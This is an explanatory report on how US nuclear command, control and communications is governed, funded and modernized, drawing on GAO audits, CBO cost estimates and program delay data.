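An emergency action message might start at a Pentagon command center, pass through a Space Force satellite to a Navy aircraft, and end at an Air Force missile silo. Different offices buy the equipment at each stage, with separate budgets, contractors and schedules. But all of it must use the same message format, hold matching encryption keys and keep the same time. If one office changes its format before the others are ready, its new radio may not work with their old ones.

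The number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of systems, because *n* systems form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. In 2017 GAO counted 62 systems in the Air Force's part of NC3, which form 1,891 pairs, and 250 systems would form 31,125. Someone has to know which pairs exchange data, even though most never do.

Reliability is also hard to judge from inside one program. Suppose an order has to pass through seven systems that each work 99 percent of the time and fail independently. The order would get through about 93 percent of the time (0.99⁷), so it would fail about once in 15 attempts even though all seven program managers had met a 99 percent target.

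A second, fully separate route of the same kind would cut the chance of failure to about 0.5 percent. If the two routes shared one of their seven systems, the chance would be about 1.3 percent. A manager responsible for one radio has no reason to look for a shared system. These figures also assume that systems fail independently, but in a nuclear attack one explosion could damage several at once.

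The department's reviewers had described the management problem before 2018. An independent review in 2014 found a "loose federation" of nuclear activities across many organizations, with no clear responsibility or accountability, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2018). The 2015 review of NC3 found that authority was similarly dispersed, equipment was poorly managed over its lifetime, and formal training was lacking. A separate internal review in 2014 recommended that one senior official oversee the whole nuclear enterprise. Officials told GAO that the defense secretary chose not to create the post because he thought a new committee would be enough.

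### The 2018 decision

The February 2018 Nuclear Posture Review required the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to produce a plan for reforming NC3 governance. On May 14 the chairman recommended making STRATCOM's commander the operational commander of the NC3 enterprise. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2020) describes two appointments that Defense Secretary Jim Mattis approved in 2018. STRATCOM's commander became the "enterprise lead", responsible for operations, requirements, and systems engineering and integration. The under secretary of defense for acquisition and sustainment became the "capability portfolio manager", with more responsibility for resources and acquisition.

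STRATCOM had proposed a longer list of powers in May 2018. Its commander would operate the system, assess its performance and risks, identify gaps, set and rank requirements, and carry out the engineering needed to connect current and future equipment. He would also approve developmental tests, oversee acquisition and argue for NC3 in the department's decision-making bodies. The list did not include control over the services' budgets. GAO's published accounts give only a general description of the version Mattis approved, so it is unclear whether he accepted every item.

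STRATCOM set up the NC3 Enterprise Center to do this work, and the center had reached initial operating capability by April 2019. *STRATCOM's New NC3 Center Reaches First Milestone* (2019), a trade-press story reposted on a blog, lists its tasks as keeping current systems working, designing and fielding replacements within ten years, and overhauling planning and force management. "Fielding" probably overstates the center's role, since the services buy and install the equipment.

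A month after the center opened, its first director, Elizabeth Durham-Ruiz, told Air Force Magazine that her staff had "identified some opportunities for alignment" between Air Force and Navy programs (*STRATCOM's New NC3 Center Suggests Program Changes*). The center had suggested changes to schedules and capabilities, but she would not name the programs, so the interview does not show whether the services accepted the changes.

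| Organization | Main role in NC3 |
|---|---|
| STRATCOM | Operates the system and sets requirements |
| NC3 Enterprise Center | Does STRATCOM's engineering, planning and integration work |
| Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment | Oversees purchases, argues for resources and tracks reforms |
| Oversight council | Brings disputes and problems to senior leaders |
| Air Force, Space Force and Navy | Fund, buy, crew and maintain most of the equipment |

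Congress strengthened the under secretary's position in the 2020 defense authorization act, which made the under secretary the principal staff assistant for NC3, the secretary's main adviser on the subject. The department's chief information officer had previously held that job. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2021) describes the under secretary's role as overseeing the acquisition of new systems and "advocating for resources," which is a weaker power than allocating them.

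### The council that Congress created

Congress created the oversight council in the defense authorization act for 2014 to oversee national leaders' communications, including NC3. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it together. Its members include the commanders of STRATCOM and NORAD, the under secretary for policy, the chief information officer and the director of the National Security Agency, which is responsible for encrypting classified government communications.

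GAO lists senior leaders of the Army, Navy and Air Force as regular participants in the council, not as members. The White House Military Office and the Pentagon's budget officials also attend regularly. The organizations that pay for most of the equipment therefore take part, but most of the council's formal members are people who use, oversee or protect that equipment.

A board of lower-ranking officials prepares issues for the council, with working groups on resources, assessments and other matters. After the 2018 reform, officials told GAO they wanted STRATCOM and the under secretary to lead on NC3 and the board to handle leadership communications that are not mainly nuclear. All three would report to the council.

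### The Air Force's share

The Air Force has tried to solve a smaller version of the same problem by treating its part of NC3 as one "weapon system", a label it normally gives to something like a bomber. A bomber has one command that represents its users and an office that manages its engineering and support. With this label, a ground radio and an aircraft terminal belong to the same system, which should make it less likely that either has no one in charge of it.

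Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the bombers and land-based missiles, is the lead command for this work, so it states what the Air Force's users need. The Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center, an acquisition organization, turns those needs into contracts and checks that the equipment works together. According to GAO, the center was the integrator in 2017 and also managed the purchase of the new radios and terminals.

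In 2016 Global Strike Command added a third organization, the Air Force NC3 Center, which manages the parts of the weapon system that the command owns. The center's officials told GAO that it also oversees training, staffing and equipment for all the Air Force's NC3 missions. By then the Air Force had raised the command's leader from three stars to four, and command officials said the higher rank had helped them get funding and management support.

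This structure started slowly. In 2017 Air Force officials told GAO that they understood the short-term maintenance needs of all 62 component systems but lacked the staff and resources to study long-term needs. The Air Force later recorded a related risk, that spending limited resources on old missiles could leave too little for modernization, and rated it as low.

Two changes have made the 2017 account outdated. The first is the creation of the Space Force, which became a separate service in December 2019 and took over the warning and communications satellites. The Air Force's 70 percent share of NC3 funding in 2017 would have included space programs that now belong to the Space Force. Both services are in the Department of the Air Force, under one civilian secretary, so the money stayed in the department. But General Stephen Davis at Global Strike Command and Lieutenant General Philip Garrant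 at Space Systems Command work for different service chiefs.

Second, the Air Force announced in February 2024 that it would expand the Nuclear Weapons Center into an Air Force Nuclear Systems Center. Global Strike Command still states requirements, as its work on the next Looking Glass aircraft shows.

According to GAO, the Navy has no equivalent single weapon system. A council of senior officials coordinates the Navy's nuclear work, including command and control. The Navy's E-130J program has its own requirements and contractor, so the new aircraft will work with the Air Force's radios only if the two services agree on the details.

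### From a stated need to a working radio

The B-52's low-frequency receiver, which serves as a backup to satellites, is an example of this division of labor. The original statement of need for the receiver is not public, so the first two steps below are based on the general division of responsibilities.

1. STRATCOM, as the command that would send the order, states the need. It decides which forces must receive messages, under what conditions and how quickly.
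2. Global Strike Command turns this into requirements for the aircraft, such as where the crew will read the message and how many bombers need the equipment.
3. The Air Force's nuclear acquisition center manages the purchase. Its Common Very Low Frequency Receiver program, which almost certainly supplies the B-52's receiver, was one of those GAO reviewed in 2017.
4. The Air Force puts the cost into its budget. The secretary of defense can change that budget, and Congress has to provide the money.
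5. The B-52 program fits the receiver and its antenna into the aircraft and finds time for the work among the bomber's other upgrades.
6. The Navy finishes the signal format. It runs the TACAMO aircraft and the shore stations that transmit at these frequencies, so an Air Force bomber depends on the Navy's work to understand the message.

If the receiver is part of the program GAO reviewed, the last installation, due in 2030, will come nearly 13 years after that review.

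STRATCOM has direct authority when it first states the need and again when it uses the finished radio. In between, it can give advice, report problems and appeal to more senior officials. The NC3 Enterprise Center exists to watch details such as the Navy's signal format, because neither the Navy's office nor the bomber's office is responsible for the whole link.

### Can STRATCOM make a service pay?

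Critics usually say that STRATCOM is responsible for NC3 but does not control the money for it. Most US combatant commands are in the same position, since they use forces that the services train and equip. Two exceptions are Special Operations Command, which has had its own budget for specialized equipment since the late 1980s, and Cyber Command, which gained control over much of the spending on its forces in fiscal 2024. STRATCOM has no comparable control over spending on NC3's aircraft, satellites and radios.

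The protected satellite terminals for bombers are a good test of the reform, because the Air Force made decisions about them before and after it. The Air Force resumed the long-postponed work in 2020, two years after Mattis's decision, perhaps because of STRATCOM's new influence. In 2023, however, it stopped the B-52 upgrade. The Air Force had technical reasons, and STRATCOM may have agreed with them, but the reform did not prevent a service from putting a nuclear communications link on hold.

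The Looking Glass mission is another example. When the Navy left it out of its plans for the E-130J, STRATCOM could insist that the mission continue but could not buy its own aircraft.

The weakness has limits, because the secretary of defense can overrule a service's budget request, and STRATCOM's commander has access to the secretary, the oversight council and Congress. A service that refuses to pay for a nuclear requirement would have to defend that choice to them. Such appeals work better for a few large disputes than for the hundreds of small choices about connectors, software versions and installation dates on which integration depends.

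Moving the money to STRATCOM would also be hard. Most NC3 systems serve conventional forces too, so someone would have to decide what share of a satellite or a bomber's radio counts as nuclear. The services would still provide the crews, mechanics and hangars. A separate budget category for NC3 can make the spending easier to see without changing who controls it.

A less drastic remedy is to agree in advance on which programs come first. In 2022 GAO recommended that the department set and apply criteria for ranking its nuclear programs. The department partially agreed but gave no plan for carrying out the recommendation, which was still open in October 2023, according to GAO's *Oversight of the DOD Nuclear Enterprise* (2023). Without an agreed ranking, STRATCOM has to argue each case separately, and a service can answer that its own programs are just as urgent.

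### What GAO found about the reform

In its 2018 audit, while the department was still designing the reform, GAO warned that giving several organizations larger roles could make matters worse unless officials wrote down how the organizations would work together. Officials admitted that responsibility was still diffuse, as had been found in 2015. GAO recommended that the department update its guidance to specify who is responsible for what in NC3, check whether laws or presidential directives also needed to change, and set out how the oversight bodies should share information.

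The department agreed and said that STRATCOM had already written an implementation plan. Four and a half years later, in May 2023, the department issued a new directive on the NC3 enterprise. In November 2023 officials told GAO that they were still updating other guidance. That is GAO's latest published entry on the subject, so it may not reflect later work.

The same audits covered the 13 recommendations of the 2015 review. The review is secret, and only the general subjects of its recommendations are public. The oversight council had closed two by October 2017, five by August 2018, seven by August 2019 and eight by May 2021. Of the other five, four still needed the council's approval in 2021, and one remained open because the Air Force had not finished work that the Navy had completed.

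These counts are a poor measure of whether NC3 has improved. Acquisition officials told GAO that they had recommended closing the four because the department now had regular processes for working on the problems, although it had not solved all of them. The under secretary's office was helping to judge its own work, because it was also responsible for tracking the recommendations and the under secretary co-chairs the council that closes them.

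In 2020 GAO also found that many completion dates in the records had passed without anyone entering new ones, so senior officials could not tell whether a late task was progressing or had stalled. GAO recommended that the under secretary require organizations to keep the information current. The department agreed but had not changed the guidance by June 2021. Congress required GAO's yearly reviews only through fiscal 2021, so these counts end there.

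Efforts to fix at least one of the 2015 problems, the lack of formal training, have produced visible results. Global Strike Command and the Air Force NC3 Center worked with a Louisiana research institute and a local innovation center to develop three levels of NC3 courses, which are now open to the entire nuclear enterprise. Green calls the courses "mature products" in *New NC3 courses strengthen the U.S. nuclear enterprise*, an article on the command's own website. The existence of the courses does not show how well graduates do their jobs.

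The department kept replacing the group that sits above the NC3 bodies and oversees the whole nuclear enterprise. In 2014 the defense secretary preferred a committee to a single official, but the committee did not get a charter until June 2019. In January 2021 the acting defense secretary created another group to take over its work. GAO reported that the new group had not met by August 2021, partly because of scheduling conflicts. In 2022 the department replaced it with nuclear-focused meetings of an existing forum, the Deputy's Management Action Group.

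| What GAO recommended | Year | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Define the roles of the 2014 committee's members | 2018 | Implemented |
| Define how that committee works with other bodies | 2018 | Closed without full action, because the department replaced the committee |
| Update NC3 guidance on roles | 2018 | Open |
| Update NC3 guidance on working together | 2018 | Open |
| Keep records on the 13 NC3 recommendations current | 2020 | Open in June 2021 |
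| Define the roles, communications and monitoring of the 2021 group | 2021 | Implemented for its successor |

In October 2023 GAO warned that so many changes put the continuity of oversight at risk. It later accepted that memos from 2022 had defined "at a high level" the roles and communication methods of the new forum for general nuclear oversight, and closed all four of its 2021 recommendations as implemented. But the NC3 recommendations from 2018 remain open.

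GAO's evidence consists mostly of missing charters, documents with old dates, and interviews. The public versions of these audits do not identify a failed message or a radio delivered late that clearer roles would have prevented. The criticism still matters, because the department's own reviewers reached similar conclusions and the most damaging examples would probably be classified. But outsiders can be more confident that responsibility was unclear than that this caused any particular fault.

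### The NC3 Innovation Alliance

In 2026 the NC3 Enterprise Center invited companies, universities and other research organizations to join an NC3 Innovation Alliance, according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM Wants Innovation Alliance To Advance NC3 Technologies*. Members sign a cooperative research and development agreement, which lets a federal organization share staff, facilities and equipment with outside partners but not pay them. These agreements usually have two parties, and STRATCOM calls this one "novel" because it is meant for many organizations working together.

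One early member is the Nebraska Defense Research Corporation, a research organization in Bellevue, Nebraska, the town next to STRATCOM's headquarters. Its *A New Collaboration for Innovation* (2026) announced in July that the work would cover cybersecurity, supply chains, networking, data science, and the use of artificial intelligence and quantum technology in command systems. The announcement gives topics and aims but doesn't describe any projects or results.

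The alliance suits the center, which has engineers but little money for equipment. The center can show companies problems that no single service is responsible for, and members can test whether their products work together before anyone signs a production contract. The center may also learn about commercial technology earlier than through the services' programs.

Small companies may find it less attractive. They would have to pay for their own work, probably obtain security clearances, and wait years for a customer. Even if STRATCOM liked a prototype, the Air Force, Space Force or Navy would still have to budget for it, buy it and find time to install it.

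## What does modernization cost, and how good are the estimates?

The best-known estimate of NC3's cost, from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), is $154 billion over the ten years from 2025 through 2034. About half is for new equipment, and the rest is for running and maintaining the system. The estimate is a reasonable summary of what the Department of Defense planned in early 2024, but it is probably too low as a forecast. It leaves out overruns, and every CBO estimate since 2015 has been higher than the one before.

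### What the $154 billion covers

CBO (2025) based its estimate on the Defense Department's spending plans and did not independently estimate what each satellite or aircraft should cost. It identified the NC3 lines in the March 2024 budget request, took the planned spending through 2029, and extended it to 2034 using each program's long-range plans. For crews and maintenance, it assumed that activity would stay at the 2029 level and that costs would rise slightly faster than inflation. The amounts are in each year's dollars, so they include ordinary inflation.

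| Billions of dollars | 2025 | 2025–2034 |
|---|---|---|
| Command and control | 3.4 | 35 |
| Communications | 4.0 | 41 |
| Early warning | 6.7 | 78 |
| Total | 14.1 | 154 |

CBO's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2014 to 2023* (2013), the first report in the series, listed the items in each row. Command and control included the headquarters of STRATCOM and NORAD, the Pentagon command center, and the E-4B. Communications included the protected satellites and their terminals. Early warning covered infrared satellites, ground radars, and the sensors that detect nuclear explosions.

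Modernization accounts for $79 billion of the $154 billion, which leaves $75 billion for operating and sustaining the system. The $75 billion includes some purchases, because CBO counts minor upgrades to existing equipment as sustainment. CBO (2023) had put modernization at $59 billion out of $117 billion. Between the two reports, the estimate for modernization rose by $20 billion and the estimate for operating and sustaining the system rose by $17 billion.

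### Shared systems

Most NC3 systems also serve conventional forces, so any estimate depends on how much of their cost counts as nuclear. In 2013 CBO counted the full cost of the systems it judged most critical to nuclear operations and none of the cost of the others. It included the full cost of AEHF satellites, for example, but excluded the Wideband Global SATCOM satellites, which lack the same protection.

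Under CBO's rule, analysts don't have to guess how much of a satellite's work is nuclear, but the rule can change the total a great deal. Suppose two satellite systems cost $10 billion each, and nuclear forces account for 40 percent of the first system's use and 10 percent of the second's. Counting only the nuclear share of each system's cost gives $5 billion, whereas CBO's rule gives $10 billion if it counts only the first system, or $20 billion if it counts both.

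CBO makes an exception for the new low-orbit warning satellites, which also track missiles for missile defense, and counts half their cost. It excludes missile defense itself and a share of the department's general overhead.

The $154 billion also excludes some command equipment that CBO counts with the missiles. The Sentinel program will refit or replace 450 silos and 45 launch centers, connect them with fiber-optic cable, and develop equipment that allows crews in aircraft to launch the missiles. In July 2024 the department raised its estimate for Sentinel to $141 billion in 2020 dollars, $34 billion more than the estimate behind CBO's figures. Most of the recent growth came from the silos, the launch centers and the changeover from Minuteman III. CBO left the extra $34 billion out of its ten-year total for nuclear forces because nobody yet knew in which years it would be spent.

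CBO used only the unclassified budget in 2013. It said that budget covered the vast majority of nuclear costs, but that some intelligence programs with secret budgets might include costs related to nuclear weapons.

### The allowance for overruns

The $154 billion estimate assumes that every program stays on budget. CBO allows for overruns only for the nuclear forces as a whole. It estimates those overruns at $129 billion over ten years, based on past cost growth in similar programs. Of that, $78 billion is for the Department of Defense and the rest is for the Department of Energy, which builds the warheads.

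CBO does not publish NC3's share of the $78 billion for overruns, but it can be roughly estimated. NC3 makes up 27 percent of the Defense Department's planned nuclear spending, and 27 percent of $78 billion is $21 billion. However, overruns are more common in new equipment than in routine operations, and NC3 has only about 23 percent of the department's nuclear modernization budget, which would make its share about $18 billion. With either share, NC3's ten-year cost would be between $170 billion and $175 billion.

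The $79 billion estimate for NC3 modernization may still be low. In 2013 CBO cited a GAO review of 96 major weapons programs, whose combined costs had grown about 40 percent beyond their first full estimates. The same growth would add about $32 billion to NC3 modernization. The comparison is imperfect because the current budgets of some NC3 programs already include past overruns.

### Real growth and the moving window

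CBO's first estimate for NC3 was $56 billion for 2014 through 2023. Its next was $52 billion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The estimate then rose to $58 billion in CBO's 2017 report, $77 billion in 2019, $94 billion in 2021, $117 billion in 2023 and $154 billion in 2025.

These totals exaggerate the growth because each covers a different ten-year period. Every new estimate drops two early years, when many programs are still being designed, and adds two later ones, when the equipment is in production and prices are higher. For the nuclear forces as a whole, the 2025 estimate dropped two years that cost $109 billion and added two that cost $174 billion. The shift in years alone raised the total by $65 billion.

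A fairer comparison uses only the eight years that two successive estimates share. CBO's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2021 to 2030* (2021) and its two successors give this comparison for NC3. The last column is the remainder.

| Estimate | Increase in the ten-year total | Increase in the eight shared years | Due to the moving window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $17 billion | $6 billion | $11 billion |
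| 2023 | $23 billion | $12 billion | $11 billion |
| 2025 | $37 billion | $29 billion | $8 billion |

Moving the period covered by each CBO estimate forward has had a fairly steady effect on the total, while cost growth in the years that consecutive estimates share has at least doubled each time. In 2021 most of the increase came from the change in period. By 2025 nearly four-fifths of it came from higher costs in the shared years, which rose by 31 percent in two years.

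Higher costs in the shared years may reflect decisions to buy more as well as overruns. In 2021 the main cause was larger requests for new warning satellites. In 2023 CBO pointed to warning satellites in medium and low orbits that had not been in the earlier plans. In 2025 it cited the Space Force's decision to buy many more of them, and higher spending on the replacements for the E-4B, the E-6B and AEHF. CBO does not show how much of the increase came from buying more satellites and how much came from satellites costing more than expected. It says the comparison removes most of the effect of inflation, but an unexpected rise in prices, like the one after 2021, would still have raised budgets for the same years.

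### Why the estimate is probably low

The moving window does not affect the yearly requests, so they can serve as a check. By CBO's count, the department asked for $5.1 billion for NC3 in 2014, $7.5 billion in 2021, $10.5 billion in 2023 and $14.1 billion in 2025. The 2025 request already exceeded the yearly average in every earlier CBO estimate.

CBO's current estimate allows for little further growth. A budget that started at $14.1 billion and rose by 2 percent a year would total $154 billion over ten years, the same as CBO's estimate. Actual spending will not rise so steadily, but the estimate amounts to keeping the 2025 budget roughly level after inflation. The 2023 estimate was equivalent to similar growth, about 2.4 percent a year, but the request grew by 16 percent a year over the next two years.

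CBO's method explains much of this. Its analysts extend existing plans, so they miss programs that are proposed later. In 2013 they warned that press reports pointed to command-and-control projects that were not in the budget. CBO also stresses that its projections are not meant to predict future budgets. Budgets could stop rising once the new aircraft and satellites are in service, but most are years away from that, and no aircraft has been chosen for Looking Glass-Next.

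### The departments' own estimate

Congress also required the Defense and Energy departments to publish their own ten-year estimate. The defense authorization act for 2012 called for a yearly joint report on plans and costs for nuclear weapons, their delivery systems and NC3. As the law stood in 2019, the requirement ran through fiscal 2023. Congress told GAO to review each report.

In May 2014 the departments put the ten-year cost of NC3 at $34.6 billion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Eight months later, CBO estimated $52 billion for roughly the same years, about 50 percent more. The most likely reason for the gap is that the two estimates treated shared systems differently. The Defense Department used "weighted analysis ratios", apparently to count only part of the cost of some programs, while CBO counted the full cost of the systems it included.

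Nobody outside the department could confirm this, because it did not explain its ratios. GAO raised the problem in four successive audits:

- GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2014) faulted the first estimate it reviewed, $263.8 billion for all nuclear forces, as incomplete and unclear about its assumptions. The department had entered the new bomber and the new land-based missile at zero cost, and it had not told Congress the main assumptions behind its NC3 figures, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.
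- In July 2015 GAO could not fully verify that the NC3 figures matched the department's internal budget plans, because officials still had not written down their assumptions.
- In December 2015 GAO found the same problem in the next report.
- GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Sustainment* (2017) repeated the finding and added that the department did not explain how it chose which programs to include or how it set the ratios. The department agreed to do better.

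The next joint report seems to have been an improvement. GAO found it "generally accurate and complete based on the underlying data" and said the report had dealt with the earlier concerns about method, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Audits Defense, Energy Department Budget for Nuclear Arsenal Sustainment, Modernization*. The remaining complaint in GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Sustainment* (2019) was that the Energy Department had not given a full ten years of figures, which the department did in its July 2020 report.

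In 2017 GAO explained that it considered an estimate accurate and complete enough if it matched the departments' internal funding plans. This comparison can reveal a missing program or a copying error, but not whether the plans are realistic. If the Air Force underestimated an aircraft's cost and the joint report repeated the figure correctly, the estimate would pass.

Estimates of the total for all nuclear forces were sometimes much closer to each other than the NC3 estimates were. The fiscal 2017 joint report's total was nearly $342 billion, according to Defense Daily's *GAO Examines Nuclear Modernization Affordability In DoD, DoE Budgets*. CBO's estimate for the same ten years was $400 billion, or $344 billion without its allowance for overruns. This agreement only weakly supports the NC3 figures, because differences in one part of the total can cancel out differences in another. Both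 estimates also start from the same budget plans, so they share any mistakes in those plans.

### The fiscal 2026 requests

Yearly requests are more current than CBO's estimate but harder to interpret. The Congressional Research Service gives four for fiscal 2026.

| Program | Request |
|---|---|
| E-4C command aircraft | $1.8 billion |
| TACAMO modernization | $1.2 billion |
| ESS satellites | $1.3 billion |
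| Space-based missile warning and tracking | $3.5 billion |
| Total | $7.8 billion |
| Further missile warning and tracking money from the 2025 reconciliation law | $9.4 billion |
| Total with reconciliation money | $17.2 billion |

CBO's estimate averages $15.4 billion a year. The first total is half that average and the second is 12 percent above it, but these differences don't measure a cut or an increase.

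The $7.8 billion covers only four areas of modernization. It leaves out ground radars, headquarters, and the crews, fuel and repairs for everything already in service, all of which CBO's average includes. CBO's average for modernization alone, $7.9 billion a year, is almost the same as the total of the four requests. This is partly a coincidence, because the requests omit smaller modernization projects but probably include the full cost of low-orbit satellites that CBO would count at half.

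The $9.4 billion comes from the reconciliation law of July 2025, not the yearly appropriations that normally fund defense. The law provided a single sum that the department can commit through September 2029, and the department assumed all of it in its fiscal 2026 budget. Spread evenly over four years, the money would add about $2.4 billion a year and bring the four programs to about $10.2 billion. CBO published its estimate three months before the law passed, so it includes none of this money. Some of the satellites may serve missile defense more than nuclear warning.

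The reconciliation money raises missile warning's share of the fiscal 2026 NC3 total from 45 percent to 75 percent, which makes warning look much better funded than the rest of NC3. When that money runs out, the Space Force will have to pay for any satellites it still wants to buy from its ordinary budget.

### The fiscal 2027 request

The known parts of the fiscal 2027 request are not enough to calculate a total for NC3. The $1.5 billion for Next-Gen OPIR leaves out the medium- and low-orbit satellites, so it cannot be compared with the $3.5 billion for 2026.

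Congress may also change the request. The House Armed Services Committee wants to authorize money for the polar warning satellites. If Trump gets more defense money through reconciliation, funding for 2027 would again come from two laws, making it as hard to compare with other years as funding for 2026.

### A budget category for NC3

Congress tried to make these calculations easier in the defense authorization act for 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service, Section 1631 created a "unified major force program" for NC3 and required a yearly assessment of the budget for sustaining and modernizing NC3. The Defense Department has sorted its budget into major force programs since the 1960s, using broad categories such as strategic forces or research and development. The new category should show NC3 spending by the Air Force, Space Force, Navy and other agencies as one total.

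The accuracy of such a total depends on what it includes. In 2013 CBO explained why it did not rely on the existing category for strategic forces. That category included the B-1 bomber, which has no nuclear mission, and the entire cost of the B-52, which spends much of its time on conventional missions, but it left out the early-warning satellites and radars. The category came to $10.8 billion in the 2014 request, while CBO counted $14.9 billion in nuclear costs at the Defense Department. Officials also have to decide what to include in the new category.

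There is little public evidence that the category has made spending easier to follow. CBO still built its 2025 estimate from individual budget lines, but the budget it used came out only about three months after Congress created the category. In January 2026, two years after the law passed, the Congressional Research Service's primer for members of Congress still listed separate requests for a few programs and took its overall figure from CBO. The department may give the committees a fuller account in unpublished documents.

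## What have auditors found across the programs?

Since 2013, GAO has warned that the Department of Defense commits to NC3 equipment before knowing enough about it. The July 2026 annual assessment covers six programs that belong to NC3 or carry warning data for it, and five of them are late. The stated causes are mostly software, missing parts and trouble fitting equipment together. Unproven technology, which GAO emphasizes most, explains less of the delay.

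### How GAO judges a program

Auditors look for evidence that a program is ready for its next large commitment of money. At the start of development, they check its critical technologies, which are the new technologies, or existing ones used in a new way, that the equipment needs to work. Engineers rate each technology on a scale of nine readiness levels. At level 4, the parts work together in a laboratory. At level 6, a prototype works in realistic conditions, such as a vacuum chamber that imitates space. At level 7, it works in the real setting, such as an aircraft in flight. GAO wants level 7 before development begins but accepts level 6 for satellites because testing in orbit is difficult.

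Before production, auditors check whether the design has stopped changing. For years GAO's rule of thumb was that engineers should finish at least 90 percent of the drawings by the critical design review. Correcting a drawing costs little, but once a factory has started making the part, every unit has to be reworked. For the ESS communications satellites, the critical design review comes after the production award instead of before it.

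The schedule also needs slack, or spare time, because it can slip even when every supplier is fairly reliable. Suppose a company needs six deliveries before it can finish a satellite, and each has a 90 percent chance of arriving on time. If the deliveries are independent, the chance that all six arrive on time is about 53 percent (0.9⁶). If a few weeks of slack raised each delivery's chance to 98 percent, the chance for all six would be about 89 percent.

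More recently GAO has scored programs on seven practices, drawn largely from its study of 14 successful companies:

- start with a minimum viable product and improve it later
- collect feedback from users
- keep a "digital twin", a computer model that updates itself with data from the real object
- keep a "digital thread" that gives everyone the same current design data
- test a complete digital prototype
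- test a physical prototype linked to the digital tools
- build from modules that others can replace.

The evidence comes from program documents, interviews and a questionnaire GAO sent to 72 programs for the 2026 assessment. Much of it is self-reported, but auditors compare the programs' answers with documents. That comparison led them to dispute the Navy's claims about the E-130J.

### The NC3 reviews of 2013 to 2017

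Congressional defense committees asked for a series of reviews of NC3 purchases. GAO lists what it produced:

| Date | Product | Access |
|---|---|---|
| December 2013 | Report on the FAB-T satellite terminals | Restricted |
| January 2014 | Briefing on known gaps in NC3 | Classified |
| February 2014 | Report on how NC3 terminals perform | Classified |
| March 2014 | Summary of the January briefing | Public |
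| June 2015 | Report on several modernization programs | Public |
| 2016 | Briefings on Air Force oversight and programs | Classified |
| January 2017 | Report on the 2016 briefings | Classified |
| May–June 2017 | Updated briefings | Classified |
| August 2017 | Summary of the updated briefings | Public |

Only three of the nine reports are public, but the titles of two closed reports give their main conclusions. The title of the December 2013 report begins "DOD Needs More Knowledge Before It Commits" and refers to production of the terminals. The Air Force awarded Raytheon the production contract six months later. Auditors used the title of the February 2014 report to call on the department to assess the whole system's performance better and close gaps in its operation.

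The public summary of March 2014 covered the department's progress in fixing known weaknesses and its efforts to transform the system. In June 2015, auditors followed with an update on several modernization programs.

For its August 2017 report, GAO examined eight Air Force programs: two stages of a very low frequency receiver, two stages of the terminal for bomber bases, FAB-T, the Minuteman emergency communications upgrade, a mission-planning system, and equipment for presidential voice conferences. Auditors chose programs that were among the most expensive, served senior leaders, or met another critical need. They read planning documents and recent progress reports, interviewed officials, and recorded a risk wherever a program's plans departed from good practice.

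All eight programs were making progress, but four had compressed schedules, so any problem in developing, producing or installing their terminals could cause a delay. Two programs, possibly among those four, had only draft schedules and planned to enter development without a key engineering review. In this review, engineers check that users' requirements are technically possible and affordable before the government signs a development contract. If they discover after signing that a requirement is impossible, the government has to renegotiate with a company that already has the contract.

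GAO wrote that these two programs "continue to plan" to skip the review, which suggests that auditors had raised the point before. Officials replied that they would revisit the acquisition strategies before finalizing them.

Auditors also found in 2017 that the Air Force had studied only the short-term needs of its 62 component systems, which may help explain the compressed schedules. A service that doesn't know when a radio will wear out is likely to start replacing it late and then have to hurry.

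Auditors made no recommendations in 2017, and the department made no formal comments. GAO publishes whether agencies have acted on its recommendations, but without a recommendation there is no such record for the promise to reconsider the two strategies. The report also doesn't name the programs with compressed schedules, so outsiders can't check which of them later ran late.

### Do the same problems recur?

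The table compares the NC3 and related satellite programs in the July 2026 assessment. It leaves out the Sentinel missile, although that program includes command equipment. The months for the E-130J come from Trevithick's reporting, because GAO gives only the length of the delay. The earlier date for the medium-orbit satellites comes from GAO's 2025 reporting.

| Program | Event | Earlier date | Date in the 2026 assessment | Stated cause of delay |
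|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-Gen OPIR, geosynchronous | First launch | 2023 | October 2026 at the earliest | Sensor software and engineering, then a crowded launch schedule |
| Next-Gen OPIR, polar | First launch | 2028 | September 2028 | No delay |
| Medium-orbit warning, Epoch 1 | First launch | September 2026 | May 2027 | Parts shortages, long waits for components, integration |
| Low-orbit tracking, Tranche 1 | First launch | April 2025 | May 2026 at the earliest | Late laser terminals and sensors, integration |
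| Low-orbit data transport, Tranche 1 | First launch | September 2024 | September 2025 (launched) | None given |
| E-130J | Production decision | About April 2028 | April 2029 | Existing equipment too heavy for the aircraft |

Two of these dates are outdated. The geosynchronous satellite has moved to another rocket and has no firm launch date, and the first tracking launch appears to have slipped past May.

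Compressed schedules, a problem found in 2017, have recurred. GAO found no slack in the schedule before either geosynchronous launch. The Space Development Agency expects to demonstrate its first tracking satellites in low orbit in January 2027, less than six months before it starts launching the next batch.

The agency also told GAO that it does no formal assessments of technology or schedule risk for its data-transport satellites. It leaves the contractors to do informal assessments. This saves time and paperwork, but the agency then relies on the judgment of the companies whose work it is supposed to check.

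The E-130J resembles the two 2017 programs that planned to skip an engineering review, except that the Navy did have an independent assessment. It signed the development contract despite the warning about weight. An early review helps only if officials are willing to change the plan in response. The Navy had a reason to go ahead, since waiting would have used up some of the time left before the E-6B retires.

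Parts shortages now affect both the medium- and low-orbit satellites, though they don't appear among the causes in the public 2017 report. GAO has found that programs run a greater risk of delay if they don't study their suppliers before production. In 2026, 31 of the 48 programs GAO scored had done such a study or planned one.

Immature technology is harder to identify as a cause. GAO reports that all 18 critical technologies on the geosynchronous satellites were mature by July 2025, yet the first satellite was completed four months late. Many of the E-130J's radios and other mission systems already exist, and the difficulty is fitting them into a lighter aircraft. A scale that rates technologies one by one can miss this kind of problem.

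These examples don't refute GAO's argument, because a 2025 rating doesn't show how mature the warning satellites' technologies were in 2018, when Lockheed Martin won the contract. Immature technology may have caused some of the early delay.

### Long schedules and moving milestones

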